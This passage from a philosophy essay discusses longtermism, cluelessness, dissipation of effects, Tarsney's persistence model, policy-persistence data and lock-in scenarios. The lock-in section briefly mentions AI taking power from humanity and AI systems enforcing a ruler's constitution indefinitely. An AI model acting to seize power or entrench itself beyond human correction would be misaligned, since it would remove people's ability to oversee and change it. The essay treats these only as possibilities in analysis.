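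The count becomes much larger if the order of events also matters. Shiller imagines a million societies, each of which can take any of 10¹⁰ sets of social features in each of the next 10,000 years. The number of possible histories then has about 100 billion digits. But if seven billion people shuffled one deck each, the number of possible results would have about 469 billion digits. In about four years, one fifty-fifty event per person per month would also produce enough branches to match the number of possible histories.

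The second premise needs more support. One of Shiller's reasons is that an act works through coincidences. Turning one die in a cup before the shake may change how all the dice land, but it doesn't make sixes more likely. Another reason is that any bias would have to survive across possible histories that soon have little in common. For sparing Angie to make a twentieth-century genocidal dictator much more likely, its effects would have to keep favouring that outcome in 735, 951 and 1429. In some of these histories, kingdoms replace Rome and Christianity flourishes. In others, the Sasanian empire, which ruled Persia in our history, spreads across Africa, and Manichaeism becomes Europe's main religion. Unless Angie was genetically unusual, her descendants would have the same range of characters as anyone else's, and it is hard to see why they would make dictators more likely in all these histories.

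### Two coins and a hundred tosses

The remaining reason is that every later event can also change the course of history. Shiller illustrates this with two biased coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Somebody picks a coin and tosses it. If it lands on its usual side, they toss it again. Otherwise, they switch to the other coin. They continue for a hundred tosses.

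Under this rule the next coin is always the one biased towards whatever has just come up, so each toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.98. Let pₙ be the probability that toss n matches the bias of the first coin. The next toss matches it if toss n did and the result repeats, or if toss n did not and the result reverses:

pₙ₊₁ = 0.98pₙ + 0.02(1 − pₙ).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

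pₙ₊₁ − ½ = 0.96(pₙ − ½),

so each toss removes 4 per cent of whatever advantage is left. Since p₁ = 0.98 = ½(1 + 0.96),

pₙ = ½(1 + 0.96ⁿ).

For the hundredth toss, 0.96¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017, and the probability of a match is about 50.8 per cent. Someone who starts with the heads coin therefore gets heads on that toss about 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for someone who starts with the tails coin, a probability shift of about 0.017. Shiller's preprint gives the shift as less than 0.01, which is correct only if one compares either coin with an even chance. The error doesn't affect his point, since 0.017 is still far below the shift of 0.96 after a single toss.

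The coins show how an effect can fade, but not how fast effects fade in history. If each toss has a chance r of reversal, the shift after n tosses is (1 − 2r)ⁿ. The shift halves about every 17 tosses if r is 2 per cent, but is still 0.98 after a hundred tosses if r is one in 10,000. Shiller chose 2 per cent for the example, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a religion or a form of government.

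### Where the argument could fail

Shiller admits that nobody knows whether any events are truly chancy. If the laws of nature determine everything, an exact act leaves only one future open, so there is nothing to sample. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, offers some help, because people do not choose exact acts. Suppose arriving at the pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a history full of Buddhas and Einsteins, while arriving one millisecond later would lead to Hitlers and Stalins. Nobody could use this information even if God told them, because nobody can time their arrival so precisely. A person can choose whether to go to the pub, and going could lead to any of a wide range of histories.

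Hájek thinks the chances across such a range are much steadier than the outcomes. How a coin lands depends on tiny details of the toss, but the chance of heads is one half whoever tosses it. He expects the same of pub visits and future Hitlers, though he concedes this is a little harder to show. If he is right, something close to dissipation could also hold in a deterministic world, provided chances still make sense there. Shiller's own argument covers only chances that are part of the fundamental laws.

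It is less clear that the futures an act leaves open are as good as random. A huge number of possible paths does not guarantee this, as another of Hájek's examples, the Galton board, shows. Balls dropped from the top of this upright board bounce left or right at each row of pegs and pile up at the bottom in a bell shape. With 100 rows, a ball has about 10³⁰ possible routes, but moving the release point one bin to the left still moves the whole bell one bin to the left. Adding rows reduces the probability shift, from about 0.08 with 100 rows to about 0.008 with 10,000, but the average landing place stays one bin further left however many rows there are.

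Unlike the coins, the board has nothing that tends to undo the original push. If the value of the future behaves like the ball's position, an act could have a lasting effect on expected value even while its probability shift faded towards zero. As evidence that history is more like the coins, Shiller argues that nobody can foresee a lasting direction in any routine act, and that people seldom find one in hindsight. This is decent evidence against large lasting effects, but much weaker evidence against very small ones, which no historian could detect and which could still matter if the stakes were astronomically large. Shiller's conclusion is also only probable. Even a truly random sample is occasionally unrepresentative, so a few routine acts may shift the odds a good deal without anybody knowing which they are.

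Shiller's argument covers more than trivial acts, since he counts introducing a future couple and even murdering a would-be parent as routine. But he thinks some special acts clearly do affect the far future, perhaps indefinitely, and his reasons for treating futures as a random sample do not apply to an act that someone chose because it has a lasting bias. Hájek compares giving to Oxfam with going on a killing spree. He is almost certain that the chances of different outcomes centre on a lower value after the killings, although he has no idea how either history would turn out. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that people can have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Neither Hájek nor Burch-Brown shows how long the advantage lasts.

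### Why unknown effects cancel in expectation

Even someone who rejects dissipation altogether needn't worry about every stranger they delay. Greaves assumes determinism and accepts that the effects of helping the old lady grow without limit. She also denies that the good and bad effects actually cancel out. Suppose each later effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the others. The total is then a random walk, and its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh the help itself, so the chance that helping leads to the better history is only about 50 per cent.

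But the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If each possibility has probability p and the dictator would do harm D, together they change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past by −pD + pD = 0, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, where people don't know the far effects and have no reason to expect them to favour one act over the other. The effects don't cancel in this way under complex cluelessness, where people have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

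Lenman had anticipated and rejected this reply. The reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, that principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is a half. If they are red, blue, green and so on, the probability of red is much lower, and the principle gives no way to choose between the two lists.

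Greaves answers that the principle needs limits, but that giving it up completely would be too great a loss, since standard reasoning about medical trials, for example, starts from something like it. Mason argues similarly in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that nobody can give the principle an independent defence, but practical reasoning cannot do without it. Hájek is sceptical of using it even for the old lady. Greaves's answer seems good enough in that case, because each story about the effects of helping her has a matching story about ignoring her, and there is no rival list of possibilities. Anyone who thought helping old ladies was nine times as likely to produce dictators as ignoring them would need to give a reason.

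Lenman also thinks it is "surely a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing an act will have no important effects. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay that borrows the title of his paper, replies with the example of a magic box. Opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can tell which. A decent person would care deeply about the result and want more information, as they would not if they knew the box was empty. They would still have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut. Ignorance therefore affects what people should feel and investigate, but it need not change what they should do. It also doesn't make a visible benefit smaller, so saving one life is worth just as much when other, unknown lives are at stake.

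Greaves and Shiller would give the same advice about the old lady, but for different reasons. In Tarsney's terms, simple cluelessness is an epistemic problem, while dissipation is closer to a lack of control. If Shiller is right, even someone who knew all the objective chances would have little reason, based on the distant future, to prefer one routine act to another.

Accidents are therefore a poor reason to give up on steering. People who campaign for a peace treaty will also hold meetings and delay traffic, and so change who is born in every later generation. They have no reason to expect those changes to favour war, and if Shiller is right, the changes will hardly affect the chance of war. But later chance events can also reduce the campaign's intended effect, so an ordinary push does little to steer the future unless it leads to something that seldom reverses, with lock-in as the extreme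 case. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of peace by 10 percentage points, and that each year afterwards peace has a 2 per cent chance of turning into war, and war the same chance of turning into peace. By the calculation for the coins, less than a fifth of a percentage point is left after a century. If the chance of reversal were one in 10,000 each year, 9.8 points would be left.

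## What would make a deliberate change last

Tarsney's account has four factors. Importance and tractability matter to any attempt to do good, while persistence and complement persistence determine whether the good reaches the far future. Persistence is easy to achieve on its own. A rustproof object deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, but it won't make any important difference.

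### If others would have done it anyway

Suppose a campaign persuades a country to ban child labour. The ban then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being repealed each year, so it lasts a thousand years on average. But opinion was already turning, and without the campaign, somebody else would have had a 10 per cent chance each year of getting the same ban passed.

Let a be the yearly rate at which the country would lose the ban, and b the yearly rate at which others would introduce it. The campaign's effect after t years is the chance that the country has the ban then, minus the chance that it would have had it anyway. That difference shrinks as e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ᵗ, and adding it up over all future years gives

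1/(a + b) = 1/(0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9 years.

So the campaign gains the country only about ten extra years of the ban. Making repeal ten times rarer would add about a month, while halving the chance that others would act would add nearly ten years. In the two-coin chain, a and b are both 2 per cent, so each toss removed 4 per cent of the remaining advantage.

### A model of lasting differences

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is the public health grant, worth about 10,000 years of healthy life, which counts as 1 unit of value. The second pays for work to prevent human extinction, such as research on new pathogens. In the model, the second grant does no good for the first thousand years. Its whole value comes from making it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists at the end of that period, which is t = 0.

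Events after that can cancel the difference, so that it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. A war or a pathogen could destroy the civilisation the grant helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. If these events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e⁻ʳᵗ.

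If humanity never leaves the Solar System, a civilisation produces the same value every year. This is the steady-state model:

EV = p vₑ ∫₀ᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival that the grant buys, vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, and T is the last date at which a civilisation could exist. In the cubic-growth model people also settle other stars:

EV = p ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ n(s(t − d))] e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

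where vₛ is the yearly value of each settled star, s is the speed of expansion, d is the date when it begins, and n(x) is the number of stars within distance x of Earth. That number grows roughly with the cube of the distance, as the volume of a sphere does.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | a share of what all humanity could achieve |
| vₑ | 600,000 units a year | 6 billion years of healthy life a year, as today |
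| vₛ | 30,000 units a year per star | 300 million people per star |
| s | a tenth of the speed of light | a fairly cautious guess |
| d | 0 | settlement begins a thousand years from now |
| Star density | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light year within 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond | the Milky Way and its supercluster |
| T | 10¹⁴ years with settlement, 5 × 10⁸ without | the last stars burn out; Earth may become too hot |

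The figure for p assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by 1 percentage point if everybody worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 of the roughly 10¹⁶ hours that humanity will work in that time, and p is that fraction of the 1 point. Tarsney thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, because early work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than later work. Keeping r constant is also meant to be unfavourable to longtermism, since some people expect the risk of catastrophe to fall as humanity spreads out.

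With these figures, the extinction grant is worth more than the health grant if r is below about 0.000135 a year (1 in 7,400) in the cubic-growth model, or below about 0.000000012 a year (1 in 83 million) in the steady-state model.

The thresholds are so far apart because r affects the two models very differently. Without settlement, the value of the grant is roughly p vₑ/r, so an r ten times smaller makes it ten times as valuable. With settlement, the number of stars grows as t³ while expansion stays inside the Milky Way, and

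∫₀^∞ t³ e⁻ʳᵗ dt = 6/r⁴,

so an r ten times smaller makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable. The table gives its value as a multiple of the health grant.

| r per year | With settlement | Without settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 1 in 100, but sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that they would hardly matter before the stars burn out. The steady-state threshold looks very demanding, but it depends on the other cautious figures. If the grant raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System came to hold a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, r would only have to be below 0.006.

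### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Nobody knows r, or whether anyone will ever settle other stars, and averaging over this uncertainty favours the extinction grant. If someone thinks settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and that r would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 10⁻⁶ or less, the chance of both is one in a million. Multiplying 47 million by that chance gives 47, so the extinction grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant to this person.

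Nearly all of that value comes from the case in which both assumptions hold and the grant prevents extinction. The chance of this is 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Someone who had made such a grant every second since the Big Bang would have less than a 1 per cent chance of having helped in this way even once.

The expected value rises further, from 47 to about 158 billion, if there is a one in a million chance that each settled star will power computers running 10²⁵ happy simulated lives. An anonymous reviewer thought the probability of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make its contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

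One way to test how much a choice depends on such chances is to ignore the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and check when the ranking changes. On pessimistic figures, Tarsney suggests, ignoring chances of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough to put the health grant ahead. On optimistic figures, the cutoff might have to be 1 in 100 million or higher. Philosophers disagree about whether any probability is too small to act on and, if so, how small. The case for the extinction grant is therefore much more secure for people who already think that survival is easy to influence and that a surviving civilisation would be stable.

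Since so much depends on r, Tarsney thinks it may be better to prevent extinction than to reform institutions or values. Reforms are easier to undo, and other people can more easily achieve them later.

### How long ordinary laws last

Nobody can measure r for a whole civilisation, but researchers can measure how quickly ordinary reforms are reversed. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

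Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Comparing all policies would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive. Measures that get 50.5 per cent of the vote are probably very similar to those that get 49.5 per cent, so if their later histories differ on average, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

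Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Many of the losers had passed at a later attempt, usually within the first few decades, which is how complement persistence fails in practice. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also found evidence of repeated attempts in votes on preserving land, where municipalities that narrowly rejected a measure held about 0.5 more referendums on average.

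Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries. According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRISS profile of his research, he attributes this persistence to changes in political interest over time. People care about a policy around the time of the vote and then turn to other things, so a law can remain in force after most voters have stopped wanting it. The effect was much the same across topics and political leanings, so bad laws presumably last about as long as good ones.

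The study covers close votes, which may differ from easy victories. It tracks whether a policy or some version of it is in force, and doesn't measure whether the policy did any good. A state that rejects one animal welfare law might pass a different one that has much the same effect, and the study could miss this. Policies that attracted more attention persisted less. All the state laws in the sample existed under one federal constitution, with no revolution or foreign conquest, so their survival is weak evidence of what would happen in a greater upheaval.

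The gap between winners and losers starts at 100 percentage points on the day of the vote and falls to about 40 after a century. At a constant rate, the gap would shrink by about 0.9 per cent a year, leaving about a hundredth of a percentage point after a thousand years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since most of the loss happens early, but no data show by how much. A century is also only a tenth of the way to the start of Tarsney's model. In the cubic-growth model with an r of 10⁻⁵, the extinction grant takes about a million years to produce nearly all its value, ten thousand times as long as the longest period in the study.

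### A push before the switching stops

A change that fades over centuries can still have a permanent effect if lock-in occurs before it has completely faded. Suppose the person with the two biased coins has to keep whichever coin they are holding after 20 tosses. The chance that it is the coin they started with is ½(1 + 0.96²⁰), or about 72 per cent. Someone who started with the heads coin therefore has a 72 per cent chance of keeping the heads coin for good, compared with 28 per cent for someone who started with the tails coin. This gap of about 44 percentage points is permanent. If lock-in came after 100 tosses instead, the permanent gap would be only about 1.7 percentage points.

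People trying to steer civilisation don't know when lock-in will occur, or whether it will. Suppose that after each toss there is a 1 per cent chance that the switching stops for good. The average permanent gap is then

(0.01 × 0.96)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.19.

This is close to the rate of lock-in divided by the combined rates of lock-in and fading, or 1/(1 + 4). If lock-in were a hundred times rarer, the gap would be about 0.002. An early push can therefore matter a lot even though its effect fades, as long as lock-in comes soon enough. A push made just before lock-in keeps nearly all its effect, but by then more people may have noticed the stakes, and some of them will push the other way.

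### How lock-in might happen

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events within the lifetimes of people now alive could have effects that last for much of civilisation's existence. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. These effects could last even if society kept changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the value of the far future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

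The argument assumes that people are reasonably likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and that AGI will then make technology advance extremely fast. MacAskill thinks this could remove several sources of change within decades.

Laws change partly because the people who wrote them die and others interpret them differently. Forethought, drawing on the paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could prevent this. That power would write a constitution, train an AI system to understand and enforce it, and give the system authority over military and police robots. It would also store copies of the system in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. An original copy could check that later systems still had the same goals as they learned and changed,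 as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what the constitution meant instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in a similar way if they could inspect each other's AI systems well enough to know what those systems would do.

Death also limits how long one person can hold power. Digital minds would not age, and medicine might eventually stop ageing in biological people too. Digital minds could also copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to copy himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

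Even rulers who died could pass on their values exactly if they could design the next generation, whether AI or human. Such a dictatorship would need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose never to doubt again, and others might face social pressure to make their loyalty permanent.

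Other changes would reduce the threats to whoever was in control. New inventions have often overthrown existing powers, but society might one day discover nearly everything there is to discover. Better forecasts would help rulers avoid blunders and prepare for natural disasters. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. A dictator in control of it might never have to listen to an opposing argument. Forethought also suspects that a world dictator would be unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

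If defence became much easier than attack, early claims could last without any world government. Star systems might be very hard to conquer, so whoever got there first could keep them indefinitely. If the rule were that whoever reached a star system first owned it, the groups with the most power when settlement began would own almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a more principled scheme could still rest on a mistaken principle. Groups could start making these claims soon after AGI. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it.

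Lock-in could begin with power that is secure for only a short time. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's chance of lasting depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first term and halves with each new term, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term, the government will eventually fall, but because each term is twice as long as the last, it still has a 12 per cent chance of surviving for ten million years.

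### Extinction and what might follow it

Some longtermists accept that most effects fade but make an exception for extinction, which looks permanent. Forethought argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation while Earth remained habitable. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be a 25 per cent chance that the region stayed empty. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would then be worth 75 per cent less than if extinction left the region permanently empty.

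Tarsney suggests that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could alone exceed the steady-state threshold. That seems doubtful, because at the threshold rate such a species would have a 99.8 per cent chance of appearing within 500 million years. A 50 per cent chance over the same period implies a rate about one-ninth of the threshold.

Preventing an AI takeover also changes what kind of civilisation exists, since the AI would probably build its own. Anyone who thinks an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one is already comparing two inhabited futures. If people can make that comparison, Forethought sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance. The argument gives us less reason to treat extinction differently from other lasting events, but it doesn't make the comparisons any easier.

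Preventing extinction might achieve very little even if civilisation then survived for a long time. Tarsney raises the possibility that a civilisation could move between good and bad institutions for so long that its expected value is close to zero. He thinks this unlikely, because the good and bad possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly.

### Upheaval, distance and mistakes

Civilisation has been changing constantly, which is a reason to doubt that anything will stay fixed. Forethought replies that past change needn't continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. This is a fair answer to the claim that lock-in is impossible. But a roulette ball always stops and civilisation might not, so the case for lock-in depends on whether the proposed mechanisms would work.

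Some of these mechanisms might cause more upheaval instead. If people could redesign themselves and their children, values might change faster than ever, and groups that could still adapt might defeat groups that had frozen their beliefs. An immortal elite that couldn't keep up with new technology might lose its position. Lock-in therefore seems to need several of them at once, since even a perfectly enforced constitution won't last if a more adaptable neighbour can conquer the country.

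It would also be hard to control a civilisation spread across the galaxy. On Tarsney's figures, the far edge of the Milky Way is at least 130,000 light years away, so a message from Earth and its reply would take more than 250,000 years. A central government could not respond to a rebellion there in time. Each colony could have its own copy of the AI that enforces the rules, but then every copy would have to keep enforcing them faithfully without supervision. Distance is less of a problem for early claims on stars, and might even protect them, because a faraway colony is hard to attack.

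A lasting effect may also depend more on luck than on foresight. Forethought suggests that the American founders might end up influencing the very long-run future if the United States is the first country to build superintelligent AI and uses it to enforce institutions based on their liberal ideas. The founders intended their constitution to last, but nobody in the eighteenth century could have foreseen the events that would make it last for millions of years.

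Finally, later generations might fix a mistake, and making a rule permanent would prevent this. Suppose a rule has an 80 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 20 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm a year. If later generations would keep a good rule but repeal a bad one after 50 years, the expected value over a thousand years is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = 700. If nobody can repeal the rule, the expected value is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,200.

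Forethought also worries that a generation able to choose its children's values might preserve its own errors. Max Planck thought science usually progresses because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Moral progress may work in a similar way, and choosing children's values might end that process. But leaving values open is also risky, because later generations could abandon good ones. People who feared a future fascist regime could think it reckless not to lock in their own values, and fascists who feared liberal democracy could reason the same way.

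## Harmful side effects that are hard to foresee or weigh

A change that lasts for centuries gives its side effects centuries to do harm, and people who plan large changes often don't see the side effects coming. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons for this in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936):

- People are ignorant of facts they would need in order to predict what their act will do.
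- They make errors, often by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again.
- They want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow.
- They believe their basic values require the act, so they don't ask where it will lead.
- Their prediction changes what other people do, as when Marx's forecast of growing misery encouraged workers to organise and so helped to prevent it.

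Careful planners can correct errors and consider effects beyond the one they want. They can do less about ignorance, and how much their ignorance matters depends on how the harm would come about.

### Freak chains and regular side effects

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, uses a distinction from the philosopher David Lewis. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it holds across many circumstances. For example, flipping a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, as long as there is power and the bulb works, and smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and histories. But suppose that Greaves's help for the old lady leads two strangers to meet and have a son, Max. That link is sensitive, because Max's existence also depends on thousands of other details of that day's traffic.

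Friederich thinks people can ignore the harm that Max might do because nobody could have predicted or controlled it, and it is arbitrary to pick out one act among thousands as its cause. If people had to answer for harms of this kind, everyone would be responsible for almost everything. But when the causal link is insensitive, the harm would follow in many circumstances, so people can have reasons to expect it. For example, a tobacco company can expect its products to cause cancer, so it can't ignore that harm.

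The distinction is a matter of degree, and it doesn't perfectly separate worrying cases from harmless ones. Friederich imagines a traveller, Alice, who has to catch a boat and reaches a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road determines whether she catches the boat, and this link is insensitive. But she has no reason to favour either road, so she can treat them as equally good and pick one. Friederich considers this case rather artificial, since it only works if Alice has no evidence at all about the roads. If she saw fresh cart tracks on one road and gulls over the other, she would have two conflicting reasons and no obvious way to compare them.

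### From geoengineering research to cooler air

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Friederich sets out how research on it might reduce the harm from climate change:

1. The research improves people's understanding of whether it is feasible.
2. Policymakers learn that it is an option.
3. Somebody draws up concrete plans.
4. Governments carry them out by releasing aerosols, which are fine particles, into the stratosphere.
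5. The particles deflect some sunlight.
6. The air is cooler than it would otherwise have been.

Once policymakers see geoengineering as a real option, at the second link, they may put less effort into cutting emissions. The research could then leave the planet warmer than if nobody had done it. The particles would also change rainfall, not only temperature. Neither side effect depends on a freak coincidence, as the Max case does, so people can't dismiss them for that reason.

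Some invented numbers show how easily a side effect could reverse the result. Suppose the research has a 60 per cent chance of making geoengineering a real option. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that governments use it successfully and cool the planet by 1 °C. The expected cooling is

0.6 × 0.1 × 1 °C = 0.06 °C.

Suppose that governments relax their emission cuts whenever geoengineering is a real option, and that this adds an average of 0.1 °C. The expected extra warming is 0.6 × 0.1 °C = 0.06 °C, which equals the expected cooling, so the research produces no expected net cooling. If the relaxed cuts add more than 0.1 °C, the research makes the problem worse. The side effect can be much smaller than the intended effect and still cancel it, because it depends on only the first two links, while the cooling depends on all six. This calculation also leaves out changes in rainfall,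 which nobody can convert into degrees. Someone would have to decide how to weigh reduced rain in one country against reduced heat in another.

Friederich points out that even a small trial, the obvious way to find out more, could weaken the commitment to cutting emissions and so cause the harm it was meant to measure.

He finds similar problems in other attempts to prevent catastrophe. Cutting nuclear stockpiles reduces a country's ability to retaliate, which can tempt an enemy to strike first. Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics may cause a laboratory outbreak or help somebody build a bioweapon. Publicising a neglected danger can give ideas to people who want to do harm. Replacing fossil fuels with wind and solar power looks safer, but governments still have to choose a policy for doing it. Subsidies for a few favoured technologies may be popular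 and reduce emissions quickly, yet make it very expensive to eliminate the remaining emissions.

### Checking a charity's side effects

Greaves's main example of an act whose far effects are hard to weigh is the Against Malaria Foundation's distribution of insecticide-treated bednets. Preventing a child's death adds a person to the population, and that child may later have children. A fall in child mortality also changes how many children other families have. If the world is already overpopulated, the harm from these population effects could outweigh the good of saving the child. Greaves isn't confident that it does, but she doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

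Friederich thinks people can investigate this worry once they divide it into more specific ones. One is that saving lives in poor countries leads to ecological collapse. William Vogt in 1948 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 made predictions of this sort, but in the decades since, life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and no catastrophe on the scale they predicted has occurred.

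The nets might also harm the places that receive them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, looked at four ways this could happen. Mosquitoes might become resistant to the insecticide, free nets might distort the local market for nets, some people in a community might get nets when others didn't, and the programme might draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. GiveWell concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

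That leaves freak chains, such as a child who survives malaria and, after many coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader. Friederich sets these aside.

GiveWell could check the side effects of handing out nets one at a time because people have done it many times in many places, and the results show up within years. Solar geoengineering has no such record, and it would affect the whole planet, leaving no untreated group for comparison. Most efforts to shape the far future have the same problem because people attempt them once, under conditions that won't recur, and the results that matter come too late for anyone to learn from them.

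But the defence of the malaria charity covers only side effects that appear within a few decades. The failure of Ehrlich's predictions is good evidence that saving children doesn't soon lead to collapse, but it is hardly evidence about whether a larger population would be good or bad for the world in 2500. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments may provide fewer of them and citizens may stop demanding them, a political effect that could take a generation to appear. Friederich has good grounds for thinking that bednets do good over the period people can study, but he hasn't shown that they do good overall.

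### Why conflicting reasons don't cancel

Unlike simple cluelessness, complex cluelessness leaves effects that don't cancel in expectation. Greaves gives three conditions for it, which apply to a person choosing between two acts:

1. They have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
2. They have some reasons to think the opposite.
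3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Any story about the effects of helping the old lady can be matched with an equally likely story about the opposite effects, but the arguments about population aren't symmetrical in this way. People who think the world has too many people appeal to different facts from people who think it has too few, so there is no reason to expect the two cases to be exactly equal in strength. No plausible principle requires people to consider a claim exactly 50 per cent likely whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. For example, a doctor with some evidence for a diagnosis and some against it needn't give it even odds.

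Friederich connects this to his own distinction. People usually have reasons to expect a good or bad side effect only if they know roughly how it would come about, so the links involved tend to be insensitive. They may understand each link quite well and still be unable to determine the overall effect. He adds that the reasons needn't balance perfectly. Someone can lean slightly towards geoengineering research and still have no good way to weigh the cooling against the effects on rainfall.

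### Whether aiming at the long term helps

In a 2020 talk to students, Greaves suggested responding to complex cluelessness by trying to improve the very far future from the start. If an act's far effects make up most of its expected value, someone who chooses a charity for its measurable results is ignoring most of what matters. They might do better to look for acts whose far effects they have some reason to think are good, such as reducing the risk of extinction or of a permanent dystopia. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes Greaves as less committed to this, saying she isn't sure what the right conclusion is but considers "going longtermist" a promising route. It gives the example of Nick Bostrom's proposal to judge acts by whether they raise or lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People could then compare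 acts without predicting everything else.

Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. He accepts that people today may have opportunities that a medieval peasant lacked, because the risk of extinction may be unusually high and AI may soon lock in the values of whoever shapes it. If either is true, so much could be at stake that focusing on the long term is at least defensible. But people can affect the far future only through a series of intermediate steps, each of which can have regular side effects that are hard to add up. He concludes that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire. Someone who gave up on bednets because they couldn't weigh the side effects would have the same trouble with geoengineering, and less evidence to help them.

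Friederich makes a good case that efforts to steer civilisation are unpredictable. His evidence that they tend to backfire is weaker, because he describes how they could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do. For example, cuts to nuclear stockpiles might make war more likely, but they might also prevent one. Greaves is right that donors who fund bednets for their near-term benefits still face unknown long-term effects. Under Bostrom's test, people wouldn't have to predict every effect of an act, but they would still have to know whether it raises or lowers existential risk, which is in doubt in Friederich's examples.

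### When reasonable estimates disagree

Suppose an act would change the chance of a good future by somewhere between −1 and +2 percentage points, and the evidence doesn't favour any figure in that range. Someone who insists on a single best estimate might take the midpoint, +0.5, and go ahead. Another equally careful person might give more weight to the possible harms, arrive at −0.2 and decide against it.

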